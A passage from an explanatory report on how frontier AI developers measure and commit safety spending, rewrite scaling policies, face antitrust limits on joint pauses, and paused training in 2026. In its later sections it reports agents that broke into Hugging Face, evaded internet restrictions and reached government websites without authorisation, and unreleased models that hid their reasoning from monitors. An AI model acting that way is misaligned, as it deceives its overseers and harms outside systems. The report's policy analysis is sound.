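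These rules suit their purpose of limiting capability research, but they would make safety spending look small. A developer that wanted to look responsible would have an incentive to overstate its safety spending, and could do so by describing ordinary product work as safety. Dean and Larsen would make this harder by having an outside auditor check the figures and the developer describe a random sample of the projects it had not classed as capability research.

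By one estimate, extra checks could limit an audit's error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to evade them. If this means 6% of all computing power, an audit could easily detect that a developer had halved its capability research, but it could miss the same cut to safety research because the whole safety budget might be smaller than the error.

The choice of total matters as well. Dean and Larsen illustrate their proposal with an imaginary company that uses 64% of its computing power for capability research and 4% for other research. Another 4% runs the classifiers that look for misuse, and the rest serves customers or sits idle. If all the other research concerns safety, the company could truthfully report any of three figures:

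- 4% of all computing power goes to safety research.
- 6% of research computing power goes to safety.
- 8% of all computing power goes to safety, including the classifiers.

Anthropic's 6% is a share of research, so it probably leaves out the classifiers that screen customers' requests and may also leave out the monitoring of Anthropic's own agents. Mint reports that in August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, and that software screened every action before an agent carried it out. The software analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in all. A second system flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and about 50 a week reached a person. Screening a billion decisions must use substantial computing power, but Anthropic does not appear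 to have published the cost.

Some of the most expensive precautions, such as the delay of Mythos and the strict biology filters, use hardly any computing power and so would not raise the 6%. According to thezvi, Amodei also counts Anthropic's recent contribution of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund among the company's costly decisions. The stock might be worth far more than a year of safety research, but whether the contribution is a safety investment depends on what the fund pays for.

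### OpenAI's 20% pledge and its new monitoring

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling AI much more intelligent than people. A new team called Superalignment would lead the work. In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received close to that much and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips.

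This is the clearest known case of a developer giving safety research less than it had promised. Commercial pressure is a plausible explanation, because demand for ChatGPT was growing quickly and chips were scarce. But the refusals do not show what OpenAI used the chips for instead, and managers may also have doubted the value of the research.

OpenAI's pledge was less generous than it sounded, because it covered 20% of only the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. If a company's computing power grows tenfold, 20% of the original amount is only 2% of the new total, so OpenAI could have kept its promise while giving the team a shrinking share.

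In August 2024 Altman described the commitment more broadly, writing that at least 20% of computing resources would go to safety efforts across the entire company. These could include product testing and filtering as well as the long-term research of the original pledge. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Safety Standards* (2026), an outside record of the company's published commitments, noted in May 2026 that the document still contained a 20% claim but described no way of measuring or reporting it.

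Another 20% figure appeared in August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring for its riskiest work added about 20% to the computing cost of that work.

Some monitoring programs check a model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a problem. Others look for warning signs in its internal calculations. OpenAI stops the process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

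eWeek goes on to describe the overhead as a fifth of a computing cluster, which is misleading. If a training run needs 100 chips, the monitoring needs another 20, or one-sixth of the combined 120. OpenAI also does not monitor everything this way. If the system covered a quarter of the company's computing, it would increase the total by only 5%.

OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the monitoring, so it bears the cost itself. The company may still benefit commercially, since the monitoring protects its own systems and could help prevent another break-in, which could drive away customers and bring new regulation.

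The table shows what each company's percentage refers to.

| Figure | Percentage of what | Purpose | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 20% | Computing power secured by July 2023 | Research on controlling highly intelligent AI | Pledge for four years from 2023 |
| OpenAI, at least 20% | Computing resources across the company | Safety efforts of any kind | Commitment restated in August 2024 |
| OpenAI, about 20% | Added to the cost of the monitored work | Monitoring | From August 2026 |
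| Anthropic, about 6% | Computing power for AI research | Safety research and tests | 13 to 20 July 2026 |
| Anthropic, about 12% | Computing power for research that agents directed | Safety research and tests | 13 to 20 July 2026 |

The first two figures are promises, the third is an overhead and the last two are estimates of past use. OpenAI's 20% therefore can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 6%. OpenAI's figure could be higher or lower than 6% if it used Anthropic's definition.

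### Where restricted computing power went

A restriction can also waste computing power by leaving chips idle. OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 suggests that this waste can be small. On 20 July it temporarily shut down the service it used for training, then brought it back with tighter controls. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between then and 6 August, runs meant to test safety and security improvements used most of the computing power for reinforcement learning on models in the class of its flagship, Astra. Reinforcement learning trains a model through trial and error by rewarding good results.

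On 7 August, OpenAI restricted Astra further because of early evidence of its skill at cyberattacks. In the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week, while computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

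The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* concludes that OpenAI moved the computing power to other work. The restriction was less disruptive for OpenAI because its researchers found other uses for most of the chips. That probably also made it less useful to the public as a way to slow AI development overall, although it still reduced work on the model that worried OpenAI most.

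OpenAI did not say how much of the redirected computing power went to safety. If it all went to capability research on other models, the company accepted a delay to Astra without increasing its spending on safety research. If some went to alignment experiments, the temporary restriction let safety researchers use chips they might otherwise have had to wait for.

### Counting people and publications

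Counting safety researchers would capture work that depends more on expertise than on chips. A developer could have 15% of its researchers working on safety while giving them 6% of its research computing power, and both figures would be accurate. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track how researchers use their time as well as how much they spend on research, to find out whether automation speeds up capability more than safety.

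Staff numbers are becoming harder to interpret, however, because agents do a growing share of the work. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. A safety team of 50 people with plenty of computing power could now do more than a team of 100 without it. Moving staff to safety would accomplish less than it appears to if their agents had to wait for chips.

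Outsiders can also count what the companies publish. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke collected the titles of 59 OpenAI posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, whose current index begins in 2023. He used a Google language model to classify each work by its title as safety, capability or something else, then estimated how safety's share had changed over time.

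The share fell clearly at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI, and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. By the end of the period, the companies' shares were close enough that their uncertainty ranges overlapped or nearly did. Finke found this surprising because Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety.

Readers found serious problems with the count. Finke had not included Anthropic's separate website for alignment research, the only place where the company publishes many of its safety posts. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science that has little to do with its main AI models, which lowers safety's share of its publications. Finke replied that he would probably have to produce a second version.

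The most serious objection is that developers often publish safety research but rarely publish research that would help competitors build more capable models. A company that became more secretive about capability would therefore appear to care more about safety, which could explain some of the rise at OpenAI. The fall at Anthropic may simply be due to the company publishing more about products such as its coding agent, as Finke himself suggests.

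Finke considers the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index a much better measure. The institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, grades companies on their safety practices. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, the highest grade awarded, Google DeepMind received a C, and Meta and xAI were in the D range. The index covers more companies than Finke's count and is based on more than publications. But a grade does not show how much a company spends, because a company can improve its grade cheaply by publishing a policy it already follows.

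### Falling shares and falling amounts

No published series shows that a developer's safety spending fell as competition increased. Anthropic's computing figures cover only one week. OpenAI gave a team less than it had promised, but that doesn't show that the team's resources fell. Finke's count for Anthropic is the only one of these measures that declines over several years. Competition grew over those years, but so did the company's range of products, and the count may have missed much of its safety research.

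Even a reliable fall in safety's share would not mean that spending had fallen. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023, according to You, and was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. Suppose safety's share of this spending had dropped from 20% to 4%. The first figure is invented and the second is the rough estimate for July:

| | Total spending | Safety's share | Safety spending |
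|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $433 million | 20% | $87 million |
| Third quarter of 2026, annual rate | $40 billion | 4% | $1.6 billion |

Safety's share would have fallen by four-fifths while spending on it rose about 18-fold. Anthropic's computing spending has been growing about fourfold a year, by You's estimate. At that pace, spending on safety would shrink only if its share fell by more than three-quarters in a single year.

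Whether total safety spending or spending relative to a developer's size matters more depends on the work. A method for detecting deception in a model may cost about the same to invent however many customers the developer has, so total spending is the better guide to whether researchers can afford it. Monitoring has to grow with the number of agents and the work they do. If a developer runs ten times as many agents and only doubles its monitoring, it spends more but checks each agent's work less.

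The share also shows what managers choose when safety and capability compete for the same chips. In the example, almost all the new computing power would have gone to something other than safety. Commercial pressure could explain that, but it could also happen if safety research had fewer good uses for chips than model training did. To distinguish between these explanations, outsiders would need to know how many worthwhile safety experiments were waiting for computing power.

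The best-documented change in 2026 is OpenAI's new monitoring, which raised safety spending during intense competition for business customers. The monitoring followed a serious security failure, so it shows that an incident can lead a company to spend more despite commercial pressure, but not how much OpenAI would have spent with less competition.

Anthropic wrote that it would expect its figures to shift if developers coordinated on a slower pace, but it did not say in which direction or by how much. If developers did slow down together and safety's share of research then rose, that would be much stronger evidence than any figure available so far that competition had been holding that share down.

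## Written safety policies and promises to slow down together

Some developers' safety policies address what they would do if a rival pulled ahead while their own model still needed safeguards, which spending figures cannot show. These published rules set out which tests and safeguards a model needs before the company continues to train, use or sell it. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. The companies write these policies and can rewrite them, so successive versions show what each was prepared to commit to without its rivals doing the same.

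### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) matched each dangerous capability with a set of safeguards. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to protect it against misuse and against theft by criminals. If the company could not meet the security standard immediately, it could take temporary measures that gave the same protection. If it could do neither, it would delete the model. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the company met the standard.

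The pledge was limited even then, because Anthropic could resume training once its security was good enough, whether or not its defences against misuse were ready. In the policy, Anthropic also promised that if several temporary measures were safe enough, it would choose the ones that changed the customer experience least.

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* lists a footnote about rivals among the text added in the October 2024 revision. Under this footnote, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would add little to a risk that already existed.

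That reasoning is stronger for misuse than for loss of control, a distinction the footnote did not make. Suppose a rival's unprotected model creates a 10% chance of disaster, and Anthropic's would create the same chance on its own. A terrorist needs only one model, so adding a second might leave the risk close to 10%. But if each model could escape human control independently, the combined risk would be 19%.

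In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the pledge with version 3.0 of the policy. It has revised the policy several times since, most recently in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

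The two lists differ most for AI that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff. Anthropic recommends that a developer with such a system make a strong argument that neither state-backed thieves nor the developer's own chief executive could use it to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to do ambitious security research, keep complete logs of critical development work, systematically test how its models behave, and publish reports that outsiders review. Anthropic could do all of this and still be unable to make the argument it recommends.

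It does promise to delay in some circumstances, which depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
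| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | To delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs | One careless competitor cancels the promise |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Anthropic need not delay |

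These promises do not cover the situation that worries people most, where several developers are closely matched and at least one is careless. The second promise is especially fragile. If four competitors each had an independent 80% chance of containing the risk, the chance that all four did so would be only 41%. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each competitor, including any that kept its best model secret.

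Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and in April 2026 it clarified that it was always free to pause. Its managers would therefore decide whether to pause when the commercial cost of doing so would be most obvious.

The first two promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost or that have dramatically sped up AI progress. The July revision specified that progress at a steady overall pace would not count, even if it would have been much slower without AI's help. Anthropic warned investors in November that its models might "imminently" meet a threshold for faster progress, which suggests that these definitions could soon matter.

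The new policy makes weaker promises to stop but requires more disclosure. Anthropic must publish regular reports on the risks of its models and obtain an outside review for highly capable ones. It also publishes nonbinding safety goals and grades itself on them. Such goals can still lead to expensive safeguards. In April, Anthropic reported completing one of them, an internal study of how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Two months later, it launched Fable with the 30-day storage rule that many business customers resisted.

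### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. As conditions for any adjustment, it said it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

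The third condition is the most demanding, because a company that took it seriously could rarely justify removing a safeguard that worked. But OpenAI would itself judge whether it had met the conditions. Under the clause, a careless developer's competitors also need not bear the full disadvantage its carelessness creates for them, which is more reassuring for OpenAI than for everyone else. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework, including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, singled out this line.

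Safeguards already differ a good deal between developers. According to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*, the research group FAR.AI found in July 2026 that Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted cheap attempts to bypass their safeguards. Getting help with a cyberattack or a weapon from xAI's Grok 4.5 cost about $60. OpenAI could have cited such a result as a reason to reconsider its own requirements, provided it classed Grok as high-risk.

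Instead, OpenAI moved toward stricter rules that summer. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after its agents broke into Hugging Face and it concluded that its upcoming model Astra might have reached a critical level of skill at cyberattacks. OpenAI had used the framework to decide whether a model was too dangerous to ship, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. But the model that attacked Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to sell, so a rule about releases would have done little to stop it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes strengthening the company's safeguards at every stage of training.

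Regulation has also affected what OpenAI puts in writing. Fortune reported critics' complaints that the 2025 update made tests for political disinformation voluntary. OpenAI has since published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet specific legal obligations, which covers harmful manipulation. The two risks are not identical, but the comparison suggests that a legal duty can keep a risk in a company's written policies after the company has decided it matters less.

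### Would pausing alone make the world less safe?

Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped while others continued, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen, so it gave up the pledge in anticipation of the problem.

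Competition was only part of the explanation. Anthropic also found that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but this did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic looked for more evidence, including from a laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, largely because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A developer with no rivals would face the same difficulty, although it could wait for the results.

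Some of the safeguards may also be impossible for any company to implement alone. Anthropic was able to introduce the earlier safeguards by itself, at what it called reasonable cost. But it cites a report by the research organisation RAND that found security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have made the rules for more dangerous models easy to satisfy, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

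How much Anthropic gave up depends on how firm the old pledge was. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe it as a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company could not put the required protections in place in time. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account by someone who takes "significant responsibility" for the change, notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. But the account concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause alone, and that this was Anthropic's fault.

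Tegmark blames the developers for the race, telling Axios, "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place." He thinks the companies stalled broad regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

The record partly supports him. Anthropic says that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and that voluntary policies like its own helped to inform these rules. Some promises did therefore become law, but a duty to publish a framework is much weaker than a duty to stop, and the United States still had no federal law requiring rivals to pause together.

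A company that wants regulation can still delay it. In July 2026, a Senate committee postponed work on an AI bill, reportedly because of opposition from Anthropic and Senator Maria Cantwell, according to Transformer. They objected mainly to a provision under which developers would have reported their models' risks without making the reports public. Anthropic may have been right that the bill was too weak, but the delay left developers without federal rules for longer.

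The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving makes a different criticism, that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are all very competitive and all think the world is safest if they get there first. Yet he wrote that each has a "unilateral slowdown button that slows down all the other labs", because rivals could then move more slowly and still keep up. Gan's racing model partly supports this, although in that model a developer acting alone achieves much less than a common rule would.

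Irving's point weakens Anthropic's argument but doesn't refute it. A pause by the leader takes pressure off the others only if they use the time to be more careful, and a rival with unhappy investors might use it to catch up. Anthropic's case would be more persuasive if it had published an estimate of how much safety research it would lose by pausing for, say, three months.

### What companies would do only together

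In late July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier developers, including top executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a statement on the pace of development. They warned of "a real risk" that capability could outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to Transformer. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

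The signatories asked for the means to slow down but did not promise to do so, and endorsing the statement placed no obligation on any of the companies. The journalist Garrison Lovely thought the statement appealed to people mainly because it was so hard to object to. It did show that people at three competing companies would accept a common limit, which matters because one reason companies race is the fear that their competitors would refuse such a limit.

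In September, Amodei published his own case for a slower pace in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". But he and Altman stressed that their companies would not cut investment. They thus wanted the industry as a whole to slow down, while each kept the chips to race if the others did not.

Anthropic has begun to publish measurements of its own research without waiting for other developers, and it plans to let outside evaluators check them. This is a much smaller sacrifice than a pause, but it could make a joint slowdown more practical, because a developer will not hold back for long if it cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same.

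A company can also adopt the safety controls and outside audits in the voluntary White House accord even if its competitors do not. A signatory that ignores the accord faces embarrassment but no legal penalty. Even perfect compliance would not end the race, because the accord does not limit how fast companies develop AI.

The audits could still indirectly affect Anthropic's promise to match the protection of careful competitors. That promise depends on strong evidence about all of its competitors, which the company has few ways to get today. If auditors published detailed findings on every signatory, Anthropic would find it harder to claim it didn't know whether its rivals were careful. The findings might also show that a rival was careless, which would release Anthropic from the promise.

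A joint limit on superintelligence would also need the agreement of every company able to build it, and developers don't all want the same future. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, criticised other companies in July for trying to build "some kind of singular AI" and said no single superintelligence could be aligned with everyone. He favours many competing systems.

### The antitrust obstacle

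Altman has said that AI companies need a way to slow down that does not "feel like collusion". The worry has a legal basis in Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harm.

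A joint pause resembles a classic antitrust offence. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, considers a scheme in which developers tell each other when a model fails a safety test, stop work on similar models, and resume once they have adequate protections. He thinks this might be the most useful safety measure available, but a court could see it as a restriction of output, in which competitors agree to supply less. That would be accurate for business customers, who would wait longer for a better model and have no other supplier to turn to.

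A violation of the law requires an agreement, so a company that slows down on its own faces less legal risk. Felstead draws this distinction in discussing OpenAI's charter, in which the company promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful project that comes close to building AGI first. A promise only to stop competing might count as a unilateral decision, but assisting the other project would presumably require its consent, which begins to look like an agreement. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's published promises to react to its competitors' conduct should carry less legal risk than a pact with them.

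Legal uncertainty can deter companies even from cooperation that courts would allow. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models they had already released. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) suggests this may have been because work on unreleased models would have attracted regulators' attention. Felstead also lists other ways companies could cooperate, such as reporting accidents to each other and pooling computing power for safety work. Sharing chips could help keep safety research from losing out when each company is short of them.

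Felstead proposes several remedies:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which ensures that courts judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason. The act excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead would allow such restrictions if they demonstrably reduced a specific risk, were open to review and ended after a fixed time.
- Congress could copy a 2015 law that exempts the exchange of information about cybersecurity threats from antitrust law, and apply it to frontier AI risks.
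- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could restore and update the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, with explicit protection for safety research.
- Developers could ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan before they carry it out.

The first remedy deals most directly with a joint pause and would also reduce the damages the companies could owe. If a pause illegally cost customers $500 million, they could ordinarily recover triple that, $1.5 billion. The research act limits damages to the actual loss, $500 million in this example, for the projects it covers. New guidelines would be quicker to introduce than a statute, but they mainly describe how officials intend to enforce the law and would not stop a customer from suing.

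Information sharing seems to have better political prospects. Transformer reported that members of both parties in Congress introduced a bill in July to let AI companies share intelligence about national security threats, including attempts to copy their models by training other models on their answers. The bill is close to Felstead's second proposal, although it would protect developers' commercial secrets at least as directly as it would protect the public.

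Any exemption for pauses would need tight limits, because a joint delay can be profitable. When every developer waits, none loses customers to a better model, and all can keep charging for their existing models. A pause that began in response to a real danger could outlast it. Felstead's time limit and outside review address this risk. A government-ordered pause would largely avoid it, because the companies would not be deciding among themselves when to compete.

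### Who gains from stricter rules

Critics suspect that the leading developers want regulation because it would hurt their competitors. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the big US companies are warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage. Altman acknowledged the suspicion when he said a slowdown should not feel like "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control.

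The suspicion is reasonable, because many safety rules cost small companies proportionately more. If a law required $20 million of tests a year, they would cost 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 20% of the revenue of a developer that earned $100 million. Some competitors couldn't follow other rules however much they spent. A duty to monitor every user, for example, would rule out open-weight models.

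The companies' positions only partly fit the charge. In July, OpenAI joined Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 22 other companies in signing an open letter that urged governments to avoid "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign, but Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban. Anthropic also argues that when regulators decide who has to prove that a system is safe, they should spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens.

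Some safety rules would help the leading developers, and others would hurt them. A limit on the most advanced research would hurt them most, because followers could use the time to catch up. Mandatory tests would favour large companies unless the law exempted less capable models. Amodei supports such tests, along with chip export controls and measures against copying. The last two would directly help US developers compete with Chinese ones. They also have a security rationale, since Reuters has reported that Chinese military researchers used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train their own, according to Transformer.

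A company can profit from a rule that also protects the public, so its motive for supporting the rule does not show whether the rule is good. Lawmakers can reduce the conflict of interest by basing requirements on what a model can do, rather than on who made it or how it is distributed, and by having someone other than the leading developers write the tests. A capable open-weight model might still fail those tests because anyone could remove its safeguards and use it to build a weapon. In that case the rule would be justified, even though it would benefit the leading developers.

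## Releases, training pauses and staff departures

Safety policies leave most decisions about pausing to the developers' own managers, so the managers' decisions about releases and training runs are better evidence of their priorities than the policies are. In 2025 the most widely reported decisions favoured speed. From July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly accepted delays, and both say they gave something up by doing so.

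### Hurried tests and late reports

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the tests, reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of new models from months to days. One of them said testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some testers of a later model, o3, had less than a week.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. A program can run a model through thousands of questions overnight. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months, and a test lasting a few days could miss such abilities. The article is good evidence that OpenAI shortened its tests but weaker evidence that they became less effective.

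Developers also released models before publishing reports on how they tested them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and published its first safety report on it about three weeks later. Google called the early release experimental and said it had already run the tests. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a separate report because it did not consider the model a frontier model. A developer that publishes late may still have tested on time, but customers and outside experts have to take its word for that while people are using the model.

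### OpenAI's "code red"

In early December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff, according to The Information and The Wall Street Journal. Google's Gemini 3, released two weeks earlier, had outscored OpenAI's models on many benchmarks. Altman told staff to focus on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal, and encouraged temporary moves between teams. OpenAI postponed work on advertising, agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse.

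A rival's model can evidently change OpenAI's priorities within weeks. But the projects the company reportedly postponed were all commercial, including advertising, a likely source of revenue. Safety researchers may also have lost colleagues or chips to ChatGPT, though no public account establishes this. OpenAI's immediate worry was that people would switch to Google's chatbot, so the episode is weak evidence of what business customers wanted.

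### What departing staff said

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had struggled to get computing power, which fits Fortune's report that its requests for chips were refused. Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Leike soon joined Anthropic, apparently believing it could do better under similar commercial pressure.

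Some of Anthropic's own researchers later disagreed. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, warning that the people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. NDTV reported that he gave up his shares in the company by leaving before they vested.

Joe Benton, who had left an Anthropic safety team, published his reasons the same week. Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale* quotes him as saying that safety researchers he knows think less conscientious developers will take their company's place if it stops, but that they may help to cause enormous harm if it continues.

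Leike complained of a specific shortage, which others confirmed. Coxon and Benton described a race among all the developers, and their quoted statements do not mention a test that Anthropic skipped or a customer who wanted weaker safeguards. People who resign in protest are also unlikely to be typical of the staff.

Some employees who stayed had similar worries. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who described unreleased models that were difficult or impossible to contain in tests. Some of the models hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to the people monitoring them. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release such models safely. Some favoured keeping future frontier models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones.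 Researchers and other employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Mills's sources were anonymous and were a small fraction of the two companies' staff. They also feared decisions that executives had not yet made. The models were still unreleased, so the companies had so far done part of what the worried employees wanted.

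### OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, during a test of their skill at cyberattacks. On 18 August OpenAI cited the break-in and Astra's possible skill at such attacks as its reasons for strengthening its safeguards. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also shifted resources to safety.

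OpenAI began to roll out Astra on 3 September, soon after its August pause, and people used the model so heavily that the company temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

During such a shortage, a developer can use chips freed by a training pause to serve waiting customers. In August, OpenAI instead moved most of the chips it took from Astra's training to other models. It has published no comparable figures for September.

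OpenAI paused again after an agent got around its internet restrictions on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. This time it stopped other training, evaluations and use of tools for its most capable models. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* adds that agents had gained unauthorised access to government websites, and that it was still unclear at the end of November whether the pause had ended.

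On 28 September OpenAI halted the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*, and the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back.

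OpenAI's decision to withhold the model gave up sales more directly than any other it made in 2026, because the model was nearly ready for customers. But a model that goes beyond its instructions is also a poor product, so the company might have withheld it even if customers had been its only concern.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the delay a good decision in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). She added that developers all say they want to build AI the right way, but that the public may not be able to trust companies to judge the risk properly when they have "a competitor breathing down their neck".

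Altman and Brockman wrote on 30 November that the September pause had done OpenAI real competitive harm, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. OpenAI does not appear to have quantified that harm. Altman and Brockman also wrote that the company often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

Some of OpenAI's changes will keep slowing its work even after training resumes. A model now has to pass one safety review before employees can use it for practical work and another before customers can use it. OpenAI says its new requirements slow releases. It also believes it should train frontier models without live internet access, which probably makes it harder to train the web research agents that many businesses want.

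### Models with restricted access

Developers can also finish a model and sell it only to some customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April 2026. Business Today reported that Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted initial access. A shortage of chips may also force a developer to start with a small group of customers, so a restricted launch does not always mean that the developer gave up sales for safety.

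Musk described a similar approach in September, saying that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could choose not to deploy new capabilities publicly, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A company that does this loses revenue, but it can still use the model to develop the next one, so it falls less far behind its competitors than a company that stops training.

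"Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," Anthropic wrote in its reply to Mills. Withholding a model from the public protects people against criminals who would misuse it, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which unreleased models carried out.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, in Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive announced several delays that press reports sometimes confuse. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's release. But Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that they apply to pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous quantity of text. Scripps News' *Anthropic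 is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* agrees. Anthropic made four separate changes:

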